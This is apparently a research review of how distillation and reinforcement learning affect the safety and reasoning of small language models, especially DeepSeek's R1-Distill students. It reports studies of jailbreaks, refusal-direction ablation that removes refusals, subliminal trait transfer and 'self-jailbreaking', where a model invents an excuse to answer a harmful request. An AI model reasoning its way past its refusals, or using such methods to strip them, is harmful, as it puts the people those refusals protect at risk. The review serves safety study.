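"Adversarial robustness" in this study refers to performance on two tests, AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, not to resistance to jailbreaks. In both tests, a model classifies sentences that someone has altered to cause mistakes. A typical task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative after small changes to its wording. A model that fails may be unreliable, but it hasn't necessarily helped anyone do harm.

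The study measured jailbreak resistance separately, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.4 while DeepSeek's student scored 43.9. That fall of 11.5 points is much smaller than the 54.3-point fall on the altered sentences. The jailbreak comparison probably also reflects instruction tuning that the student never had.

The near-zero scores are suspicious because the classification tasks have only two or three possible answers, so guessing at random would give between 33% and 50%. The 8B student also scored only 10.0 on a separate test of sentiment analysis that used texts rewritten in other styles. A model that scores this far below chance is probably failing, at least some of the time, to give an answer the scoring system can read. The researchers limited every response to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some reasoning traces before the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's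 newer Qwen3 8B student also writes reasoning traces and scored 65.6 under the same conditions.

Deniz and colleagues attribute the collapse to off-policy distillation, in which the student learns only from finished text by the teacher. DeepSeek trained its students this way. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and the teacher corrects it token by token. The researchers argue that off-policy training pushes the student to give the teacher's exact tokens a probability close to 1, so that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output.

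The mathematics supports only a weaker version of this argument. For text sampled from a teacher, the average training loss is:

average of −log p(student) = entropy of the teacher + KL(teacher ‖ student)

The entropy term measures how varied the teacher's text is, and the student can't change it. The loss is therefore lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, including the teacher's uncertainty. The student becomes overconfident only if it memorises particular examples, and two or three passes through the data could cause some memorising. The newer Qwen3 8B student is also evidence against a general collapse, since DeepSeek trained it on a teacher's text too.

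The comparison with Deep Cogito changes the teacher, the training text and the method at once. It shows that two distilled models with the same starting architecture can behave very differently, but not which change was responsible. A test of the method alone would use the same teacher and questions for on-policy and off-policy students.

### How the students' refusals form

Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for behaviors that students of the same teacher might share. They studied when refusals form in four reasoning models: DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The first three are distilled, while OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with both reinforcement learning and explicit safety training.

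They gave each model 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, generated five reasoning traces per prompt, and sampled five final answers per trace. A judge scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. In all four models, scores varied much less between answers that followed the same trace than across all answers to the same prompt. The reasoning therefore affects whether the model refuses, and the decision isn't always final before the reasoning starts.

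The researchers then selected prompts for which some traces led to refusal and others to compliance. They cut the traces off after each sentence, had the model finish the response ten times from each cut, and checked how much the outcomes still varied. With DeepSeek's 8B student, the outcome was often settled early in the trace, in many cases by the first sentence. With GPT-OSS-20B, it was settled more gradually.

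The wording of the opening sentence could affect compliance even when its meaning barely changed. For a request about identity theft, the researchers forced both DeepSeek students to begin with sentences from the 8B student's traces. The table shows the average compliance score over 15 attempts.

| Opening of the trace | 8B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has asked a concerning question about the crime | 0.07 | 0.15 |
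| Someone is asking how to commit the crime | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| The model is trying to work out how someone might commit it | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Almost the same sentence, with slightly different wording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| The model is trying to work out how to teach someone to commit it | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Both students tended to refuse when the trace treated the request as another person's question, and to comply when it treated the request as a problem to solve. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the students may have inherited this habit from their shared teacher. This is plausible because most of DeepSeek's training data consists of reasoning that starts solving a problem straight away.

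The shared teacher is one possible explanation, but a trace that begins to solve a harmful problem might lead to compliance in almost any reasoning model. Trying the same openings on Qwen3-8B, which had a different teacher, or on R1 itself would help to separate the two explanations.

The 7B student also complied more than the 8B student with every opening in the table. The difference was largest for the fifth opening, at 0.40, or about 2.5 standard errors. Students can share a habit and still differ in how often it leads to harm. Size is unlikely to explain the difference, since the two models are almost equally large.

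The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B may arise because distilled models learn to imitate deliberation without learning to use it, as Yamaguchi and colleagues propose. It could also arise because GPT-OSS-20B is larger, comes from another developer and learned to reason about written safety policies. The sentence-by-sentence comparison covered 32 selected prompts per model, so it doesn't show how common either pattern is.

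In another experiment, the researchers removed a direction associated with refusal from each model's activations, the intermediate values it calculates while processing text. All four models then complied with more harmful requests. The method was less reliable than it is for ordinary chat models, and it typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal seems harder to separate from the rest of the reasoning in these models.

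### Whether hidden traits can pass to the students

A teacher might also pass on traits that nobody can see in its text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers picked up the trait, even after the researchers removed any references to it. The effect also appeared with computer code and reasoning traces.

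The effect didn't appear when the teacher and student had different base models. The researchers proved a result that helps explain why. Under certain conditions, if a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, a small training step to imitate the teacher on any text makes the student more like the teacher in general. The result doesn't guarantee this when they start from different parameters.

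R1 and the checkpoint before it started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, while the six students started from Qwen and Llama models. Hidden traits are therefore unlikely to have passed to any of the students. If the students share a habit because of their teacher, it probably came from content or style visible in the training examples, such as how a trace opens. Searching the examples for refusals, hazardous material and typical openings is a reasonable way to look for the teacher's influence.

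If a researcher distills a new set of models from a different teacher, that teacher may share a starting point with the student at only one size. QwQ-32B, for example, was trained from Qwen2.5-32B. If it taught Qwen2.5 students at 7B, 14B and 32B, hidden traits could pass to the 32B student alone, because only that student would share its starting point. The resulting difference would look like an effect of size. Choosing a teacher from outside the students' family avoids this problem.

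## Compare distillation and reinforcement learning for their effect on safety

The R1-Distill models learned to reason by imitation but stand in for models that learned from rewards. Researchers could test how this difference affects safety by training two copies of the same starting model, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's reasoning and the other with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The closest published comparison, at 32B, found that SFT made an instruction-tuned model much more harmful and RLVR made it slightly more harmful. Evidence from other sizes and starting models is more limited and more mixed.

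### How each method treats a harmful request

SFT trains a model to imitate another model's text. If the training data include a harmful request that the teacher refuses half the time, a student that learned the data perfectly would also refuse it half the time, whatever it did before. RLVR only reweights the responses that the model already gives, without supplying text to copy.

Cho and colleagues put this into a formula. In their version of RLVR, the model maximises its average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. They treat each response as following one of a limited number of paths, such as refusing or complying, and assume that each path has a fixed chance of earning the reward and a fixed chance of being safe. For the best possible trained model, the probability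 of a path is then:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here the reward is the path's average reward, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

If the starting model refuses a harmful prompt 80% of the time, and refusing and complying earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and the refusal rate stays at 80%. If complying earns 0.1 more and β is 0.1, compliance has a weight of 0.2 × e, or 0.544, against 0.8 for refusal, so the refusal rate falls to 0.8 ÷ 1.344, or about 60%.

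In general, the change in the safe share equals the covariance between safety and exp(reward ÷ β) across the starting model's paths, divided by the average of exp(reward ÷ β). If reward and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and RLVR leaves safety unchanged. Cho and colleagues expect this to hold for well-designed rewards, such as those that are zero outside the target task.

### Why the formula doesn't settle the question

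The formula treats each prompt separately, as if a model could change its response to one prompt without affecting any other. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. RLVR on mathematics normally includes no harmful requests, so neither the reward nor the penalty directly affects how the model responds to them. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting point on mathematics problems, but learning to solve those problems can still change the model's refusals as a side effect.

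The formula also describes a model that has reached the optimum. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their 7B model and 0.001 for their 32B model. With β at 0.001, a reward difference of 0.001 would cut the refusal rate in the example from 80% to 60%, and with β at 0.0001 it would cut the rate to 0.02%. They also stopped training early, so their models probably never got near the optimum. If the models still refused requests after training, the penalty is unlikely to be the main reason.

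When reward and safety are not independent, the paper derives an upper limit on the change in safety from how far the path probabilities have moved. In the example, the refusal rate falls by 20 points and the limit is 51 points. If the model stopped refusing altogether, the limit would be 200 points, which is too high to rule out any change.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) observed refusals drifting in this way in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made two copies of a partly pretrained 1B OLMo-2 model. One copy finished its pretraining on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text, and the other on the same amount of text about safety. Both then received identical instruction tuning, which included refusals, and afterwards refused harmful requests at almost the same rate.

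The researchers next used RLVR with a KL penalty to train both copies on one arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the copy with web text and by 6.1 points in the copy with safety text. A second arithmetic task produced the same pattern. The reward had nothing to do with harmful requests, so the drop in refusals must have come through the parameters that all prompts share.

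This experiment also complicates the advice to test the actual starting model. Two starting models can have equal safety scores and still lose different amounts of refusal during the same reinforcement learning.

The result may not apply fully to larger, finished models. The 1B model had been trained on only about 49 billion tokens when the copies diverged. In parallel experiments with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the advantage of safety text shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 for a model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Lu and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for standard phrases near the start of each response. The two copies differed at most weakly when scored by a harm classifier.

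### Why reinforcement learning may disturb less

There is better evidence that RLVR disturbs a model's other abilities less than SFT does. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1B to 8B on one task at a time, then measured how much their scores fell on five others, two of which were safety tests. The SFT examples came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so this was distillation, though without long reasoning traces. The table shows the average loss in points for the two larger models, with slight gains shown as negative numbers.

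| Training task | Llama 8B, SFT | Llama 8B, RLVR | Qwen 7B, SFT | Qwen 7B, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 27.8 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 36.4 | −0.5 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The 1B and 1.5B models also lost more under SFT. Lower learning rates reduced this loss, but the models then learned less of the target task, even with more passes through the data.

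Chen and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the difference. Removing the KL penalty had little effect, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, without GRPO's comparison between attempts, learned less but in most cases caused similarly little forgetting. The remaining explanation was that RLVR trains on text generated by the current version of the model. SFT on the model's own correct answers, collected once before training, still caused severe forgetting. When they collected new answers at the start of each training pass, forgetting was mild or absent.

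They also simulated how this could work, representing a model as a distribution with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. Imitation stretched the distribution to cover the new target and took probability away from the old peak. The reinforcement learning objective moved the new-task peak and left the old one largely intact. With only one peak, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than imitation. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore depends on the model being able to keep old and new behaviour apart, which is plausible but not guaranteed for a large language model.

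These results don't establish that RLVR preserves refusals. An average over five tasks can hide a loss on the two safety tests if mathematics improves. Lu and colleagues also used Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle in the table, as their second task, and their 1B model lost refusals. The models differed in size and amount of pretraining, and either difference could explain the disagreement. If size explains it, reinforcement learning would itself make safety rise with size, because small models would lose more of their refusals.

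### Harm before and after training

Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models and two SFT models with their actual starting models, using the same five sets of harmful requests as in their tests of starting models. On average, the harm rate fell by 3.2 points under RLVR and rose by 24.8 points under SFT. They conclude that RLVR maintains safety while SFT reliably makes it worse.

The individual models give a different impression of RLVR. Combining the paper's results over all 1,418 requests gives these approximate harm rates:

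| Starting model | Training | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
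| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

The average improvement under RLVR comes entirely from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other four all became slightly more harmful, by 2.4 points on average. Cho and colleagues tested whether harm had risen across all six models together, so the large falls in two offset the small rises in the other four.

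Even those falls are uncertain. On BeaverTails, the largest of the five sets, the REINFORCE++ model's harm rate fell from 62.6% to 38.0% according to the HarmBench judge. But its average score from a second judge, which rates harm from 0 to 4, barely changed, from 2.90 to 2.76. The model may have started giving answers that were less useful to an attacker without refusing more often.

DeepSeek's two smallest students also started from mathematics models. If RLVR does lower harm in mathematics models and raise it in others, an RLVR series built from DeepSeek's six starting models would also distort the relationship between safety and size. Training would make the two smallest models safer and the larger ones slightly less safe, so safety would rise less steeply with size than it did among the starting models.

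Only one pair shows the effect of RLVR at two sizes. On BeaverTails, the harm rate rose from 14.3% to 17.1% for the 7B Instruct model and from 9.9% to 15.7% for the 32B. The first rise is about 1.7 standard errors and the second is 3.9, so "no change" does not fairly describe the 32B result. The second judge's average also rose for the 32B, from 1.09 to 1.35. On the other four sets, the 32B model's results changed by at most 2.5 points in either direction.

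This doesn't show that RLVR harms larger models more. Over all five sets, the rise was 1.7 points greater at 32B than at 7B, which is less than one standard error. The 32B model also had a KL penalty ten times as strong, which should have kept it closer to its starting point.

At 32B, the paper compares RLVR and SFT models trained from the same starting model, as the ideal comparison requires. RLVR added 4.0 points of harm, far less than the 15.2 points added by SFT in OpenThinker and the 34.3 in the other SFT model, but the RLVR model also gained much less reasoning ability. The gap between the two SFT models was 19 points, compared with 11 between OpenThinker and the RLVR model, so the choice of training examples mattered at least as much as the choice between SFT and RLVR.

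Neither SFT model was one of DeepSeek's six R1-Distill models, and both started from an instruction-tuned model, which only one of those six did. The +24.8-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of distillation's effect on the R1-Distill models.

### Starting from a plain model

SFT can greatly reduce harm when it starts from a plain model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve 7B models from the OLMo 3 family, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The family includes a chat version (Instruct), a reasoning version (Think), and several "RL-Zero" versions trained with reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first. The table shows the share of unsafe final answers on SorryBench.

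| OLMo 3 7B model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Plain base model | 39.0% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% |
| Think, final | 7.6% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% |
| RL-Zero, mixed tasks | 20.2% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% |
| RL-Zero, general tasks | 55.7% |

SFT on reasoning cut the unsafe rate by 30 points, probably because the examples included refusals. Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered it by 3.9 points. On AILuminate, a second set of 1,200 harmful requests, the model trained on mathematics was 3.8 points worse than the base model, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors. Cho and colleagues found a similarly small change of +2.6 points in plain Qwen2.5-7B after RLVR on mathematics.

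RLVR on mathematics therefore seems to leave a plain model about as harmful as it was. Contrary to the usual expectation, in a series trained from plain models, the distilled models could be safer than the reinforcement-learned ones, because a teacher's examples may contain some refusals and a mathematics reward contains none.

The other RL-Zero versions show how much the task matters. Their unsafe rates differ by 45 points, although the models are the same size and from the same family. Researchers who make claims about the effect of reinforcement learning on safety need to specify which rewards the developer used. Latif and colleagues warn that the released models differ in both data and objectives, so the comparison can't show exactly why general training had the worst result and instruction-following the best.

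The OLMo results also include reinforcement learning after SFT, which is closer to how developers make most reasoning models. From the end of SFT to the final Think model, the unsafe rate fell from 8.9% to 7.6% on SorryBench and rose from 13.8% to 15.3% on AILuminate. These differences don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because direct preference optimization came between it and SFT and raised the unsafe rate. But the two later stages together changed the unsafe rate far less than SFT had.

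### Reasoning models at 32B

Comparisons between finished models appear to favour reinforcement learning much more strongly. Jiang and colleagues tested three reasoning models of the same size, all derived from Qwen2.5-32B. The Safe@1 scores below use greedy decoding.

| Model | Starting model | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 97.1% | 64.0% |
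| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (plain) | 50.5% | 57.2% |

QwQ-32B-Preview is an early reasoning model from Alibaba, and Sky-T1, from the NovaSky project, learned from another model's reasoning. Both were trained from the same starting model, so the starting model can't explain the gap of almost 46 points between them on StrongREJECT. Sky-T1 and the R1-Distill model have nearly the same score despite having different kinds of starting model. This suggests that Sky-T1's training removed most of the advantage of an instruction-tuned start, at least for direct requests.

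The difference is smaller under jailbreak. QwQ scored 6.8 points above the R1-Distill model on WildJailbreak, which is about 1.6 standard errors.

The first row can't safely be read as the result for reinforcement learning, because Alibaba has published little about how it trained the Preview. More is known about its successor, QwQ-32B. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a product of large-scale reinforcement learning but leaves its starting model blank. Alibaba hasn't published the full training method for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much safety training they had. If QwQ had a stage of reinforcement learning for harmlessness, as R1 did, its high score is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding correct mathematics.

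Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to measure how often models rejected harmful requests. QwQ-32B, a reinforcement-learned model, rejected 95.0% of StrongREJECT requests, the same share as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The distilled models OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B rejected 46.0% and 49.4%. Under jailbreak, QwQ rejected only 10.7%, compared with 13.3% for the Instruct model and about 5% for the two distilled models. A reinforcement-learned model can therefore reject most direct requests and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

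Alibaba released no checkpoint from before QwQ's reinforcement learning, so Zhao and colleagues tried to infer the effect of that training by switching QwQ's thinking off. Its rejection rate under jailbreak rose from 10.7% to 59.7%, which is more than four times the rate of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so QwQ without thinking can't be treated as the model before reinforcement learning. The result shows that a model that has learned to refuse can still lose most of its refusals when it reasons.

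### Self-jailbreaking

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes one way this happens. It reports that models trained on harmless mathematics or code problems often recognise that a request is harmful, then reason their way to answering it. Asked for a way to steal customers' credit card details, for example, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. The paper calls this self-jailbreaking because the model produces the excuse that an attacker would normally have to write.

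Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models from 0.6B to 32B on 313 StrongREJECT requests. Harmful requests succeeded less than 5% of the time against what the paper calls the base models, and between 60% and 95% of the time against the reasoning models. Self-jailbreaking occurred in 20% to 60% of the successful requests. The rates are high partly because the judge counted an answer as unsafe if it gave even one non-trivial detail or some vague guidance. Yong and Bach also fixed the length of reasoning at 500 tokens, although this length can change safety considerably.

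The paper reports self-jailbreaking after SFT, after reinforcement learning alone, and after both. If that is right, reinforcement learning offers no special protection. But the evidence for reinforcement learning alone comes from two models, and according to a footnote in the paper, Nvidia made one of them, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, by applying reinforcement learning to a distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen. Its unsafe answers could come from DeepSeek's distillation, Nvidia's reinforcement learning or both. The footnote also lists Qwen2.5-Instruct as the distilled model's base, but DeepSeek started its 1.5B student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

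The other model is UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, which learned from about 47,000 mathematics problems. The paper gives its starting model only as "Qwen3", which could mean the pretrained base model or the post-trained model Alibaba made from it. If it was the post-trained model, reinforcement learning may again have followed distillation, since Alibaba distilled at least the 8B model in that family. If it was the base model, its attack success rate of below 5% would be surprisingly low, and the comparison may have used a different version. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning had both SFT and reinforcement learning, so it can't be used to separate their effects either.

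The evidence for SFT is much stronger. The s1.1 models at 7B, 14B and 32B were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Instruct on only about 1,000 reasoning examples. Yong and Bach studied the 7B model using directions in its activations that track compliance and the perceived harmfulness of a request. In 102 cases, they compared a self-jailbreaking sentence with a replacement generated from the same point in the trace. The original sentences raised the compliance measure by an average of 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the replacements changed both by 0.2 or less.

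The researchers prevented most of the damage by adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to s1.1's training data. The retrained 7B model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. About 37% of its safe responses still contained a self-jailbreaking sentence, but the model refused anyway. Imitation therefore doesn't have to destroy refusals. The effect depends heavily on whether the training examples include refusals, and it is not known whether DeepSeek's 800,000 examples do.

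Reasoning also causes part of the problem, whatever the model's training. Latif and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using the same parameters in both conditions. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers from 47.1% to 52.8% at 0.6B, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7B, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4B, and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8B. The increase was smaller in the two larger models, and at 8B it was just short of statistical significance. A comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning should therefore test both kinds of model with thinking on and off, since the two methods may teach different amounts of reasoning about harmful requests.

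### Distillation at 7B, 32B and 70B

Zhao and colleagues also compared distilled models with their instruction-tuned starting models at three sizes. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model rejected.

| Starting model and student | StrongREJECT, before | StrongREJECT, after | WildJailbreak, before | WildJailbreak, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to OpenThinker-7B | 95.2% | 37.3% | 10.7% | 12.5% |
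| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to OpenThinker-32B | 95.0% | 46.0% | 13.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to s1.1-32B | 95.0% | 49.4% | 13.3% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.6% | 89.2% | 19.5% | 28.3% |

On direct requests, distillation lowered the refusal rate by 58 points at 7B, 46 to 49 points at 32B and only 6 points at 70B. Size may not explain this trend, because the 70B pair also differs in family, developer and set of examples. The 70B student is the only R1-Distill model in the study. Its rejection rate under jailbreak rose by almost 9 points, and Zhou and colleagues also found that this student resisted jailbreaks slightly better than its starting model.

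Rejection rate can also understate a distilled model's safety if the model has learned from R1 to give a safe answer with a warning instead of refusing.

The two OpenThinker models are the fairest test of size, because they come from the same project and model family and started from the same kind of model. On StrongREJECT, the larger student's rejection rate was 8.8 percentage points higher than the smaller one's. The percentages are consistent with 480 responses, perhaps eight to each of the 60 requests in the short version of the test. The 8.8-point difference is between about one and three standard errors, depending on how much responses to the same request varied. On WildJailbreak, the larger student's rejection rate was 6.7 points lower.

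The starting models showed neither trend. Their rejection rates on direct requests were almost identical, and the larger model did slightly better under jailbreak. The differences between the two OpenThinker sizes therefore arose mostly during distillation.

In the RLVR pair from Cho and colleagues, by contrast, the 32B starting model was 4.7 points less harmful than the 7B, and it was still 3.0 points less harmful after training. Most of the original gap therefore remained after reinforcement learning. If larger experiments confirmed this difference between the methods, a distilled series would mainly measure how much refusal each size keeps or gains from the teacher's examples, while an RLVR series would mainly measure how safe the starting models were. The two series could then show different trends even with the same starting models. But each comparison covers only two sizes, the tests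 differ, and starting models that already reject 95% of requests leave little room for a trend to appear. Testing the idea requires harm rates before and after both kinds of training, from the same starting models, at more than two sizes.

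## Allow for the difference in reasoning ability

A distilled model and a reinforcement-learned model of the same size can differ greatly in how well they reason. DeepSeek measured the difference at 32B by training the base model Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science questions and comparing it with the R1-Distill student built from the same base model. The table shows the share of problems each model solved, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

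| Test | Distilled 32B | Reinforcement-learned 32B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6% | 47.0% | 25.6 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2% | 40.2% | 17.0 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1% | 55.0% | 7.1 points |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 94.3% | 91.6% | 2.7 points |

The reinforcement-learned model scored below the distilled 14B student on all four tests, and below the distilled 7B student on both mathematics tests. If the two 32B models differed in safety, their difference in reasoning ability could be one reason.

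A reasoning gap that varied with size could change the trend in the distilled models' safety scores, while a constant gap might shift all the scores without changing the trend. DeepSeek reports one other reinforcement-learned score, for a 7B model that solved 22.3% of AIME 2024, 33.2 points below the distilled 7B. This suggests a wider gap at small sizes, but the reinforcement-learned 7B came from an older generation of Qwen, which may explain part of the difference.

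If distillation does improve small models' reasoning the most, its effect on the safety trend depends on whether better reasoning makes a model safer or more harmful. If safer, small distilled models gain the most safety and the distilled trend is too flat. If more harmful, the distilled trend is too steep.

### The students' reasoning scores

DeepSeek's scores for its six students also show that reasoning doesn't improve evenly with size. The Codeforces column gives a rating like those human competitors receive in programming contests.

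| Student | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1189 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1481 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1691 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 1633 |

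Among the Qwen students, the AIME score rises by 26.6 points from 1.5B to 7B and by 14.2 from 7B to 14B, but by only 2.9 from 14B to 32B. The Codeforces rating still rises by 210 over that last step. One plausible reason is that the students have little left to learn about AIME problems from their teacher, R1, which scored 79.8% itself. R1's Codeforces rating was 2029, which left the students more room to improve.

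The choice of reasoning test therefore affects what a study concludes about reasoning and safety. From 14B to 32B, the StrongREJECT score in Jiang and colleagues' main test rose by 7.7 points, although that estimate is imprecise. Safety would seem to improve with almost no contribution from reasoning if reasoning were measured by AIME, but the two would seem to improve together if it were measured by Codeforces.

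### Comparisons that found a smaller gap, or the reverse

Mistral compared the two methods at 24B parameters and found almost no difference. In *Magistral* (2025), its distilled model solved 65.4% of AIME 2024 and its reinforcement-learned model 65.8%. The distilled model did better on programming and on AIME 2025, while the reinforcement-learned one did better on MATH-500 and GPQA. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score to 70.7%.

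Boizard and colleagues calculate average scores of 60.71 for Mistral's distilled model and 58.91 for its reinforcement-learned one, and of 71.55 and 58.45 for DeepSeek's. They cite both comparisons as evidence that distillation works better for small models. But their Mistral average includes two majority-vote scores, for which the model answers each question 64 times and its most common answer is graded, and their DeepSeek average leaves such scores out. Without the majority-vote scores, Mistral's averages are 54.2 and 53.8. On the four tests that both companies used, Mistral's reinforcement-learned model was ahead by about half a point.

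*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning on eight base models from 0.5B to 8B parameters, using the same questions for both. Reinforcement learning did better on seven of the models. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests for six of the eight models.

| Starting model | Distilled | Reinforcement-learned | Lead of reinforcement learning |
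|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 35.8% | 40.3% | +4.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1% | 64.6% | +3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.6% | 72.6% | +1.0 point |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.1% | 82.2% | +2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 84.7% | 79.3% | −5.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 64.7% | +28.1 points |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the only model that did better with distillation, is the starting model for DeepSeek's 7B student. It often answers by writing Python code and then making up the code's output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this habit because answers produced this way were often correct, while distillation removed it because the teacher's examples contained no code. The gap between the methods can therefore depend on the kind of starting model, which also changes across DeepSeek's series.

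At 32B, the researchers compared models that others had already trained. The reinforcement-learned DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B averaged 93.6%, a model distilled from R1 91.4%, and a reinforcement-learned model from SimpleRL-Zoo 85.1%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning also outperforms distillation at this size, and suggest that the SimpleRL-Zoo questions were too easy for a 32B model. But the two reinforcement-learned models differ by 8.5 points, so this conclusion depends on which of them represents reinforcement learning.

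### How data, teachers and training could explain the disagreement

Mistral's result differs from DeepSeek's mainly because Mistral's reinforcement learning worked better. On AIME 2024, each company's distilled model scored 7 or 8 points below its teacher. The reinforcement-learned models were much further apart: Mistral's 24B scored 65.8% and DeepSeek's 32B scored 47.0%. Too little training probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's low score, since its run lasted over 10,000 steps.

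Mistral had two possible advantages. It started from an instruction-tuned model, while DeepSeek started from a base model. It also cut about 700,000 mathematics problems to 38,000 by removing those that were unsuitable, too easy or never solved. GRPO provides no training signal from problems at either extreme of difficulty, so this filtering probably made training more efficient. Neither company tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

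The amount of distillation is a likelier explanation for Javaheri and colleagues' results. Their student models learned from roughly 8,000 examples in a single pass, while DeepSeek's learned from 800,000 in two or three. Their usual teacher was a 14B model, far weaker than R1. Results for Llama-3.1-8B, which DeepSeek also used, show how much these differences could matter. On MATH-500, the model scored 24.2% after their distillation and 59.0% after reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek's distilled version scored 89.1%.

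More passes through the same small dataset didn't help. With a harder set of questions, the 0.5B student solved 47.4% of grade-school problems after one pass and between 45.5% and 46.3% after two to five. Adding hundreds of thousands of new questions might still help, since the extra passes only repeated the same 8,000.

The limit on response length may also have favoured reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per response, while DeepSeek allowed 32,768. The distilled 32B model scored 90.2% on MATH-500 under the shorter limit and 94.3% in DeepSeek's own test. The higher score would have beaten DAPO's 91.6%. The tests also used different sampling settings, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

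The same token limit could explain why teachers that reason at length produced worse students. When Qwen3-14B replaced the usual teacher for the 7B student, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 83.5% on grade-school problems and from 75.4% to 38.2% on MATH-500. Harder problems need longer reasoning, so truncated responses would lower accuracy more on MATH-500, but the researchers didn't report how many responses ran out of tokens.

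Heavy distillation from a strong teacher, as in the R1-Distill models, can make a student much better at reasoning than a reinforcement-learned model of the same size. With lighter distillation or a better reinforcement learning recipe, the reinforcement-learned model can match or outperform the student, so these results don't show that either method is always better.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning

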